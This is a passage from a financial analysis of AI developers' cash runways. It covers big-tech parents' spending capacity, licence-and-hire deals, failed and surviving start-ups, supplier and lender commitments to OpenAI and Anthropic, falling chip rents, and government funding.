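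The plans extend well beyond 2026. The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments at these four companies and Oracle, about five times what the five companies' operations brought in during 2025. Some of the commitments are unrelated to AI, and only part of the total falls due soon because it includes energy contracts and leases of up to 30 years. But a lease still binds a company if its managers change their minds, so parents with large commitments have less freedom to cut back than they had in DeepMind's early years.

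Alphabet and Meta could draw on their savings for roughly three years if their operating cash flow stayed at its 2025 level and they spent the planned maximum every year. Alphabet would be short by $40 billion a year and Meta by $29 billion. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had about $127 billion in cash and securities, and Meta had about $82 billion. This estimate excludes dividends and share buybacks, which both companies could stop. They can also borrow much more cheaply than OpenAI, and their cash flow would have to grow by only about a quarter to cover the shortfall.

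Shareholders have so far objected to particular plans more than to AI spending in general, and they seem willing to accept enormous spending while they can see sales rising alongside it. Meta's shares fell 11% in one day in October 2025 after it raised its spending forecast. On 29 January 2026, just after Meta announced another large increase, they rose about 10% because its advertising revenue was growing quickly. Microsoft's shares fell about 10% the same day, after it reported record capital spending and slightly slower cloud growth.

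Shareholders also have less power at some companies than at others. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a narrow majority of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. No shareholder has such control at Amazon or Microsoft, so those companies would have to take a long fall in their share prices more seriously. Both also sell computing power to other companies, and Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so either could stop developing its own models without leaving AI.

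Covering a developer that burns $45 billion a year, as OpenAI expects to in 2026, would take 27% of Alphabet's 2025 operating cash flow or 39% of Meta's. Both shares are within or not far above the range that Reality Labs has taken from the profit of Meta's apps, so a determined owner could bear the cost for years. But the same cash flow must also pay for the data centres, and it comes largely from advertising, which companies tend to cut in a recession. If Alphabet's operating cash flow fell by a fifth from its 2025 level while its spending stayed at $205 billion, its yearly shortfall would rise from $40 billion to $73 billion, and its savings would last less than two years.

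## What became of AI developers that ran short of money or had nothing to sell?

A developer without a rich parent company has to keep getting money from outsiders. The table covers thirteen such developers, all much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Six reached a turning point between March 2024 and January 2025, when a larger company hired their researchers, their backers rescued them, or they stopped competing at the frontier. The other seven had not reached one as of the latest reports, so the table gives their approximate age in December 2026. Revenue and losses for Zhipu and MiniMax come from the audited accounts in their Hong Kong listing documents. Most of the other figures come from press reports and company announcements.

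| Developer | Founded | Money raised | Yearly revenue | Years to turning point | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | 2022 | $1.5 billion | little | 2 | Microsoft hired most of its staff |
| Adept | 2022 | $414 million | little | 2.5 | Amazon hired two-thirds of its staff |
| Character.AI | 2021 | over $150 million | small | almost 3 | Google hired its founders and 30 researchers |
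| Stability AI | 2019 | over $100 million | $11 million (2023) | 5 | New investors and suppliers rescued it |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | over $500 million announced | small | 5 | Stopped competing on large models |
| 01.AI | 2023 | several hundred million dollars | $14 million (2024) | under 2 | Stopped training its largest models |
| Zhipu | 2019 | about $1.7 billion | $43 million (2024) | none after 7 | Listed in Hong Kong |
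| MiniMax | 2022 | about $2.1 billion | $31 million (2024) | none after almost 5 | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Moonshot | 2023 | over $2 billion | not published | none after almost 4 | Trains open models |
| Mistral | 2023 | about €2.8 billion by late 2025 | run rate over $400 million (early 2026) | none after almost 4 | Sells to businesses and governments |
| Cohere | 2019 | about $1.6 billion by late 2025 | run rate $240 million (end of 2025) | none after 7 | Sells to businesses and governments |
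| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $3–7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion | none | none after 2.5 | Has no product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | at least $2 billion | run rate of a few hundred million dollars (2026) | none after almost 2 | Launched a product after eight months |

### Licence-and-hire deals

In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each licensed a start-up's models and hired its founders and researchers without buying the company. Each start-up used the licence fee to pay its investors and carried on with its remaining staff. The licences were non-exclusive, so the start-ups could still use their own technology.

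Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, had raised $1.5 billion from backers including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates, thanks to the reputation of its co-founders, according to om.co (2024). One of them was Mustafa Suleyman, who had also co-founded DeepMind. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* that Microsoft hired Suleyman and another co-founder, along with most of the 70 staff, in March 2024. Fast Company breaks the payment into $620 million for the right to sell access to Inflection's model and $33 million for a promise not to bring claims over the hiring. Microsoft had little interest in Inflection's products, according to Fortune (2024), so most of the licence fee was probably payment for hiring its people.

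Inflection guaranteed its shareholders $1.50 for every dollar of equity and expected to pay out $380 million. At that rate, the money would cover only about $253 million of investment, a sixth of what the company had raised. In *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, Hu and Varghese list the venture capital firms Greylock and Dragoneer and "some other investors" as receiving that return. The remaining investors must have received less or kept their shares. Reid Hoffman had interests on all sides of the deal as a co-founder of Inflection, a partner at Greylock and a member of Microsoft's board.

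Adept trained models to operate other software. Amazon hired its chief executive, four of his co-founders and two-thirds of its staff, and licensed its models and data, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. The Information reported that Adept presented the deal as necessary. Adept said that training its own general models would have required much more fundraising. Its investors did worse than Inflection's favoured ones. They had put in $414 million and would only get their money back, while the company itself would receive about $25 million, according to *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024).

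Character.AI's investors did best. Its co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021, frustrated that it hesitated to release their conversational AI, according to Contrary Research. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to get them back. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that shareholders received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the company's earlier $1 billion valuation. Buying every share at $88 would have cost about $2.5 billion, nearly the whole payment. The remaining employees received ownership of the company, according to EM360Tech.

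Google paid about $84 million for each of the 32 people it hired from Character.AI, and Microsoft paid at least $9 million for each person it hired from Inflection. These figures are crude because both payments also covered a licence and a return for investors, but a developer with little revenue can still be worth a lot to a rival that wants its staff.

The arrangement protects the buyer less than it seems to. The Information noted that it had not quite worked to avoid regulators, and Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger before clearing it. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Google and Character.AI were settling lawsuits from families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children.

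### Rescue and retreat

Stability AI is the clearest case of a developer that ran out of money. The London company became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Giving the model away brought it millions of users but few customers. According to press reports, it expected revenue of $11 million in 2023 and costs of $153 million, including $99 million for compute. By early 2024 it owed suppliers about $100 million, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March.

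That June, new and existing investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave the $100 million and released Stability from another $300 million of future payments, presumably because a bankrupt customer would have paid them even less. Stability went on to make tools for games and music companies. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had already left and founded Black Forest Labs, which raised $300 million in late 2025 at a valuation of $3.25 billion.

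Aleph Alpha and 01.AI changed course before they ran out of money. Aleph Alpha, a German company, announced more than $500 million of funding in November 2023, but only about €110 million of that was equity investment. Most of the rest was research grants and promised orders. Ten months later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company turned to software that helps organisations use any model.

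Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion within eight months. In January 2025 he announced that 01.AI would stop training very large models, which he thought only the biggest technology companies could afford. Part of the training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. The company then built business software on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's.

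### Developers that stayed small

Zhipu and MiniMax kept training their own models. Their listing documents give the best evidence of what that costs.

| $ million | Zhipu revenue | Zhipu net loss | MiniMax revenue | MiniMax net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 18 | 111 | 3 | 269 |
| 2024 | 43 | 411 | 31 | 465 |
| 2025, first six months (Zhipu) or nine months (MiniMax) | 27 | 329 | 53 | 512 |

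Part of these losses, as at Anthropic, came from the rising value of investors' shares and used no cash. MiniMax's adjusted loss for the nine months was $186 million, or about $250 million a year. It had just over $1 billion in cash, enough for about four years at that rate, and it raised another $620 million when it listed in January 2026. OpenAI expects to burn about 180 times MiniMax's adjusted annual loss in 2026.

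Zhipu needed money much sooner. Its adjusted loss for the first half of 2025 was about $245 million, and it had about $355 million in cash at the end of June. At that rate, the cash would have lasted about nine months. Zhipu listed a little over six months later and raised about $560 million, enough for another 14 months at the same rate. An adjusted loss is only a rough guide to cash burn, but it suggests that Zhipu had little time to wait for a better price.

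The founder of Moonshot, another Chinese developer, told staff that the company had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash at the end of 2025 and was in no rush to go public. Moonshot's models were still among the best open ones in late 2026.

Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, found customers who want to run a model on their own machines or avoid depending on a large American technology company. Mistral's annualized revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $400 million in the year to early 2026. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, and France's state investment bank also owns shares in Mistral. Cohere's annualized revenue reached $240 million at the end of 2025, and its gross margin was about 70%.

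All five can spend less because they mostly follow the frontier. A follower can copy published methods and skip many of the failed experiments. But it has to sell at lower prices, and it stops being a frontier developer if it falls too far behind.

### Laboratories with nothing to sell

In Silicon Valley, investors now call a start-up that puts research before products a "neolab". 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 of them since 2024. Most had no revenue. Leonis compares them to biotechnology start-ups, which also spend for years before they can sell anything. But a drug company has to pass a series of clinical trials, and investors can revalue it after each one. A neolab has no such tests, so investors judge it by who founded it, who has agreed to join and how keen other investors are.

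Safe Superintelligence has gone furthest without a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence, and argues that having no products leaves more compute for research. It raised $1 billion that September and a reported $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of about $30 billion. PitchBook put its total funding before July 2026 at $7 billion, so either PitchBook counted rounds the company never announced or one of the figures is wrong. In July Nvidia bought a stake, reportedly for $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). 智东西 found only 33 people on LinkedIn who listed the company as their employer.

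The laboratory has so few staff that its spending depends almost entirely on how much compute it rents. It expects to have ten times as much within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It has not published its spending or computing capacity, so the next table is an illustration. The table assumes that compute costs $12.5 million a year per megawatt, the middle of Dylan Patel's range, and adds $100 million for staff and everything else. It also assumes that the laboratory had spent $1 billion when Nvidia invested. That leaves $7 billion if the laboratory had previously raised $3 billion, or $11 billion if PitchBook is right.

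| Compute rented | Yearly spending, $ billion | Runway on $7 billion | Runway on $11 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 megawatts | 0.35 | 20 years | 31 years |
| 50 megawatts | 0.73 | 10 years | 15 years |
| 200 megawatts | 2.6 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 500 megawatts | 6.4 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If SSI increased its compute tenfold from 20 megawatts, its funding would last about three or four years instead of two or three decades. If it started from 50 megawatts, the same increase would leave it with less than two years of funding. A laboratory without revenue can therefore last a very long time if it stays small, but it would soon need more money if it tried to match the largest developers' compute. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI's first model might be close.

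Thinking Machines Lab had a product within months of its founding. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started the company in February 2025. By June investors had put in nearly $2 billion, valuing it at $10 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). In October it launched Tinker, a service for adapting models, and in July 2026 it released the weights of Inkling, a large model it had trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling*, 2026). Its run rate had reached at least a few hundred million dollars by September, according to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*.

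Thinking Machines Lab has found it harder to keep its researchers. Two co-founders and another early member went back to OpenAI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By November a third of the team had left, some for Meta (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). In late 2025 the company had wanted a valuation above $50 billion. In September 2026 it was discussing raising $5–6 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, with about half the money coming from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). It was still preparing the round two months later. Without any revenue, $5 billion would rent 200 megawatts for about two years.

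Investors were still funding younger laboratories generously at the end of 2026. Flapping Airplanes, which started in late 2025 and wants to train AI with less data and compute, raised $1 billion in October at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). If its methods work, the money will last longer. In December Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which had 43 staff, or about $28 million per employee, according to a Financial Times report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. TypeSafe AI, which already had business customers, raised $870 million in October at a $7.5 billion valuation (TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026)), so having a product did not bring a clearly better valuation.

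Some of these valuations overstate the average price investors paid. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver, announced a $1.1 billion first round at a $5.1 billion valuation. A Forbes article translated in 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026) explains that investors bought in at two prices. The venture capital firm Sequoia and others first paid $11 million for a sixth of the company, valuing it at $55 million before the investment. About a month later, Sequoia and several other firms invested $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money. Most of Sequoia's money reportedly went in at this higher price. In total, investors paid $1.11 billion for about 35% of the company, which implies a valuation of $3.2 billion. New employees may receive share options priced closer to the higher figure, so they take more risk for a smaller potential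 gain.

### Why developers gave up

Of the six developers that reached a turning point, only Stability is known to have run out of money. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months before the Microsoft deal. Adept, Aleph Alpha and 01.AI attributed their decisions to the cost of competing or the weakness of the business, and Character.AI switched to open models after its founders left. All six reached that point within about 20 months of their largest funding round, although Stability and Aleph Alpha were five years old by then.

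A developer can have enough cash to operate for two years and still be unable to pay for a competitive model. Suppose it has $400 million and spends $200 million a year, while its rivals' next models will cost $1 billion each. If it waits a year, it will have half the money and an outdated model, and its best researchers may have left. If it sells early, it can still repay its investors. Its founders may therefore stop doing frontier research well before the cash runs out, so years of runway are a poor guide to how long that research will continue.

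The researchers generally kept working, often with far more compute. Shazeer became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models. Inflection's team formed the core of Microsoft's consumer AI unit, which later trained its own models, and Adept's founders built an agent for Amazon that operates a web browser. The original company usually stopped running its own separate research programme. Character.AI has relied on open models since its founders left, and 01.AI now largely relies on them too.

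### A small and unusual sample

Thirteen developers are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and they are not a random sample. All of them became well known because they had famous founders or raised a lot of money. Start-ups that failed to raise a first large round are missing, and most of those probably closed without attracting much attention.

None of the six turning points was a bankruptcy, but six cases are too few to show that bankruptcy is rare. Even if one in five developers in trouble went bankrupt, a group of six would contain no bankruptcies about a quarter of the time. The cases also weren't independent, since three of them ended in deals with technology giants within a five-month period in 2024, when those companies were rich and short of AI researchers. If AI spending fell sharply, several developers would need buyers at the same time, and the usual buyers might all be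 cutting back.

Founders may also blame the cost of the next model because that is less embarrassing than admitting that customers did not want the last one, and private companies rarely publish accounts that would show which explanation is true. It is also too early to know whether the survivors will last. Safe Superintelligence has existed for only about as long as Inflection had when Microsoft hired its staff.

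## Do suppliers and lenders lengthen a developer's life or shorten it?

When Stability AI ran short of money in 2024, its suppliers reportedly gave up about $400 million in present and future payments and kept it as a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to pay their suppliers more than a thousand times that amount. Several of those suppliers also own shares in the two developers or help finance the chips and buildings the developers use.

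### Investment that comes back as sales

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon paid Anthropic $8 billion for convertible notes, which are now becoming nonvoting shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction of Anthropic's finances from other companies' filings. Anthropic could spend that cash on anything. In April 2026, it agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon over ten years. Amazon records those purchases as revenue and its $8 billion investment as an asset, so the investment doesn't reduce its profit.

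Amazon's other support comes with conditions. Amazon has given Anthropic a credit line that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can borrow more as its bills rise. The line closes 30 months after Anthropic's listing, in about May 2029. Amazon can also choose to invest up to $5 billion more, but Anthropic can't count on that money.

Some suppliers pay for their shares in a developer partly with credits for their own services. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and that much of it consisted of cloud credits. If a dollar of computing costs the supplier 65 cents to provide, buying $10 billion of shares entirely with credits costs it $6.5 billion. The developer can use credits to train a model but not to pay its researchers, so credits make its cash last longer only to the extent that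 they replace computing it would otherwise have bought.

Critics call these deals circular financing, because a supplier's own money returns to it as sales and makes demand look stronger than it is. The criticism fits Amazon's deal with OpenAI better than its deal with Anthropic. Amazon's $8 billion is only 7% of the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with Amazon, so most of that spending has to be funded by Anthropic's customers and other investors. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of signed contracts between Amazon and the two developers, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's share. Amazon's $50 billion investment would pay for 36% of OpenAI's total.

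Supplier investment has lengthened OpenAI's life so far. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion it raised in early 2026. If OpenAI receives the full amount, it should end 2026 with about $113 billion, enough to last 2.8 years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2027. Without Amazon and Nvidia's money, and with no other investors replacing it, OpenAI would have $33 billion, enough for ten months.

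But suppliers can change what they offer, as Nvidia did when it cut its planned investment in OpenAI from $100 billion to $30 billion. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to spend as much as $105 billion supporting a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. The first 800 megawatts should open by 2028. That support may get the campus built, but it doesn't give OpenAI cash for other bills, and OpenAI will owe rent once the buildings open.

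### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (Ward, 2026) reports that an amendment to the company's prospectus on 10 November 2026 raised its purchase commitments and leases from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September, and some payments stretch to 2045. The table compares Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud companies (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*) with its much looser contract with SpaceX.

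| Supplier | Term | Total, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | at least 121.3 | 16.5 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | at least 110.0 | 11.0 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 | at least 44.9 | 6.7 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
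| SpaceX | To May 2029 | nearly 45 | 15 | On 90 days' notice |

Dina quotes the draft prospectus on the minimum: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of computing from Google over the term, it would owe another $31.3 billion for computing it never used. The Amazon contract has a similar clause.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to agreements that one side can still end or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site, according to Walker (2026), in *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI infrastructure commitments*. But only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due in the first year, so Anthropic has almost no room to cut its bills in the year when a sudden shortage of cash would hurt most. Walker also reports that the total leaves out a further $150–175 billion that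 Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to Kahn, enough to cover less than two months of the $70.7 billion. It has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Even if those forecasts are sound, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be slower than the plan allows for.

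Developers accept these terms partly because long contracts are cheaper. If a long contract costs 30% less than renting by the month, committing saves a developer money only if it uses more than 70% of the capacity. Committing to too little capacity can also be expensive, as Anthropic's third-quarter loss shows.

### The best figure for OpenAI

Most of the figures reported as OpenAI's compute commitments, which range from $600 billion to $856 billion, are spending forecasts. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $600 billion by 2030. In July, DIGITIMES's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026) reported a projection of $750 billion. A company presentation from the same month gave a figure of about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), although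 that figure may include infrastructure that the lower ones leave out.

The best figure for the contracts OpenAI has signed is AIStockWire's $730.4 billion, as of mid-November. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion and Amazon for about $138 billion. The other $42.4 billion is with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, and the chipmaker Cerebras. The total includes some "up to" contracts at their maximum value, so the firm amount could be lower.

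Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this OpenAI could cancel. OpenAI has published no prospectus, and AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of the contracts. The contracts may require minimum payments, as Anthropic's do, or they may allow OpenAI to scale back.

The answer matters because OpenAI expects customers to pay for most of the $856 billion. It forecasts revenue of about $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. If sales grow in a straight line between those years, they will total about $945 billion from 2026 to 2030. If they fell one-fifth, or $189 billion, short of that total and OpenAI couldn't cut its spending, it would burn $467 billion over the period instead of the $278 billion it expects.

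### When a cost becomes fixed

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in cash. Each year it takes in $30 billion of revenue and spends $35 billion on compute and $15 billion on everything else, so it burns $20 billion. It can cancel its compute at any time. It then signs a contract for new capacity with minimum payments of $30 billion a year.

| $ billion a year | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Cash burn | Runway on $50 billion |
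| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the contract | 30 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 2.5 years |
| Before the contract, after halving compute | 30 | 17.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 20 years |
| New capacity brings in $30 billion of sales | 60 | 65 | 15 | 20 | 2.5 years |
| New capacity brings in $15 billion | 45 | 65 | 15 | 35 | 1.4 years |
| New capacity brings in nothing | 30 | 65 | 15 | 50 | 1 year |
| New capacity brings in nothing, and the developer halves its old compute | 30 | 47.5 | 15 | 32.5 | 1.5 years |

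The rows with halved compute assume that the developer cuts research and keeps its customers. Before the contract, that cut would have extended its runway from 2.5 years to 20, but afterwards it adds only about six months. A developer that signs a contract with large minimums therefore loses much of its ability to survive by doing less research.

### Borrowing against chips and buildings

Investment funds, insurers and banks lend against data centres and the chips inside them, usually through a company set up to hold a single project. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion for such a company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The company would borrow the money to buy Google's AI chips, lease them to Anthropic, and repay its lenders from the rent. Its backers reportedly intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

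Anthropic rents the chips, so it doesn't have to pay for them up front. Buying them would have used about a quarter of the $147 billion in cash, investments and unused credit it had at the end of September. But it is still committed to paying the rent, and the September draft of its prospectus listed about $161 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom.

Broadcom also carries much of the lenders' risk. Cape Fear Advisors put the project company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could lease the chips to someone else or sell them, and Broadcom would have to help cover the loss on the guaranteed part.

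Anthropic plans to buy the chips for some data centres itself, according to Tully (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic would avoid paying a landlord's profit on the chips, but would have to pay for them upfront. Its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI would find it expensive to borrow on its own because it has no credit rating, which is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many insurers and pension funds can hold few or no unrated bonds, so an unrated company has fewer possible lenders and must pay more interest. On $50 billion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $500 million a year.

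Companies with better credit can borrow and build for OpenAI instead, but then they depend on its payments. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI runs for about five years from 2027, according to 2025 press reports. That is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in its 2025 financial year. In November 2025 the price of insurance against an Oracle default rose sharply, according to Lichtenberg. Smaller suppliers are even more exposed. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that AI developers' commitments to two young data-centre builders, SB Energy and Nscale, equalled 2,057 and 3,133 times the companies' respective annual revenues.

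### Would suppliers give way?

A supplier deciding whether to rescue a developer has to compare what the developer can pay with what other customers would pay. Suppose a cloud company has three years left on a contract worth $10 billion a year, and the developer can pay only $7 billion a year. Accepting the lower payment would bring in $21 billion. If it refuses and the developer fails, the cloud company may need six months to find new customers. At unchanged prices, it would then collect $25 billion over the remaining two and a half years, so it does better by refusing. If prices have fallen by 35%, it would collect about $16 billion and should accept the lower payment.

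Suppliers therefore have the most reason to be lenient when there is too much capacity. Those that also own shares in the developer have a second reason, since a bankruptcy could wipe out their stake. Late delivery also gives the developer some bargaining power. Microsoft told investors in October that some capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

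However, a supplier with debts of its own may not be able to accept less. If the cloud company in the example owes its lenders $8 billion a year, a payment of $7 billion leaves it short as well. Amazon is rich enough to support a struggling developer for years, but Nscale, SB Energy and single-project companies would have to ask their lenders before agreeing to lower payments. A developer with many suppliers also has to persuade several of them to accept less at the same time, when each would prefer the others to bear the loss.

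Investors already treat these companies as linked. On 8 October 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3% after a report put OpenAI's run-rate revenue about $20 billion below earlier figures. Cape Fear Advisors, the source of these figures, cautions that the timing doesn't prove the report caused the falls. OpenAI had not missed a payment, and the lower revenue figure came from a different way of counting sales. If the report did cause the falls, a default would probably do much more damage.

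One developer's financial trouble could spread to others through their suppliers' finances. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers need outside money to buy chips and build data centres, and may deliver late or not at all if that money becomes scarce. If OpenAI defaulted and frightened lenders, Anthropic's capacity could be delayed even if it had paid all its bills. AIStockWire attributes 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts it tracks to OpenAI and Anthropic, so their suppliers could not easily replace either.

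Renegotiation seems more likely if one developer gets into trouble while demand for AI stays strong and its main suppliers are rich. A general fall in demand would weaken developers, indebted suppliers and their lenders at the same time, and some suppliers might fail before they could offer developers better terms.

### Falling rents in late 2026

Rents for AI chips began to fall in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported the drop, and 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives the main figures. Rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. Other declines were smaller. One AI company's chief executive signed three- to five-year leases at 20% below October's average, and the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 chip on the rental platform Ornn fell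 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

These prices do not yet show that customers are turning away from AI. 财联社 attributes the fall partly to a new American export order that left more chips in the United States, and partly to more expensive financing and delays in building data centres, which made AI companies less eager for chips. The change in rents also depends on how many chips a customer rents. SpaceX cut the rent for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said rents for large training clusters were still rising (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out such clusters.

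Some developers ordered too much. Brokers told The Information that start-ups were quietly looking for others to take over servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business and was reselling capacity it couldn't use, according to Faisal (2026), *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. Reselling can recover part of the cost. If the developer in the table could sublet its unwanted $30 billion of capacity at 35% below what it pays, it would lose $10.5 billion a year on the contract. Its runway would be about 1.6 years, compared with one year if it found no tenant and 2.5 years if it sublet at full price.

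OpenAI and Anthropic would have far more capacity to sublet than these start-ups. If Musk is right about large clusters, they could still find tenants at good prices. But subletting even a tenth of their contracted capacity would add a great deal of supply to the market, and rents might fall further.

Lower chip rents help a developer where its contracts are short. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic is returning chips to SpaceX under a 90-day notice clause. Anthropic can't return capacity this way under its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which have minimum commitments. If rents keep falling, a rival that signed later could buy similar capacity for less.

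## Would a government pay for a developer that makes no profit?

A government can support an AI developer in five ways. It can give a research grant, which pays for a project without requiring shares or repayment. It can buy something it uses, such as access to a model. It can buy shares through a state investment fund. It can guarantee a loan, promising to repay the lender if the developer can't. Finally, it can rescue a developer that has failed or is about to, usually with an emergency loan or by buying new shares. Governments already give developers grants, buy their products and buy their shares, so the political argument is mostly about guarantees and rescues.

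### What governments paid in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or about $93 million a day. The table compares that figure with some of the larger sums of public money, taken from government announcements and press reports.

| State money | Form | $ million | Days of OpenAI's 2025 costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National Science Foundation, AI institutes (2025) | Grants to universities | 100 | 1 |
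| Canada, for Cohere's computing (2024) | Subsidy | 170 | 2 |
| US Defense Department, maximum for each of four developers (2025) | Purchase | 200 | 2 |
| Chinese city funds, in Zhipu (2025) | Shares | 250 | 3 |
| South Korea, national model project (from 2025) | Compute, data and staff for several teams | 380 | 4 |
| India, national AI programme (five years from 2024) | Mostly subsidised compute | 1,250 | 13 |
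| Saudi Arabia's Humain, in xAI (2026) | Shares | 3,000 | 32 |
| China, national AI fund (2025) | Shares in many companies | 8,200 | 88 |

China's national fund has to support a whole industry, yet all of it would have covered OpenAI's costs for less than three months. Those costs have since risen to about $255 million a day, so the same money would now last just over a third as long.

The Gulf's state funds are the most important government investors in American developers. MGX of Abu Dhabi has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. They joined the same rounds as private investors and expect a profit, so they would probably also lose interest if the shares looked overpriced. But they can wait longer than a venture capital fund. A fund the size of Qatar's, about $500 billion, could cover OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2027 with 8%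 of its assets.

A state fund's purchase of a developer's shares doesn't always bring the developer money. In 2024 an Abu Dhabi fund paid about $500 million for Anthropic shares that belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the money went to FTX's creditors.

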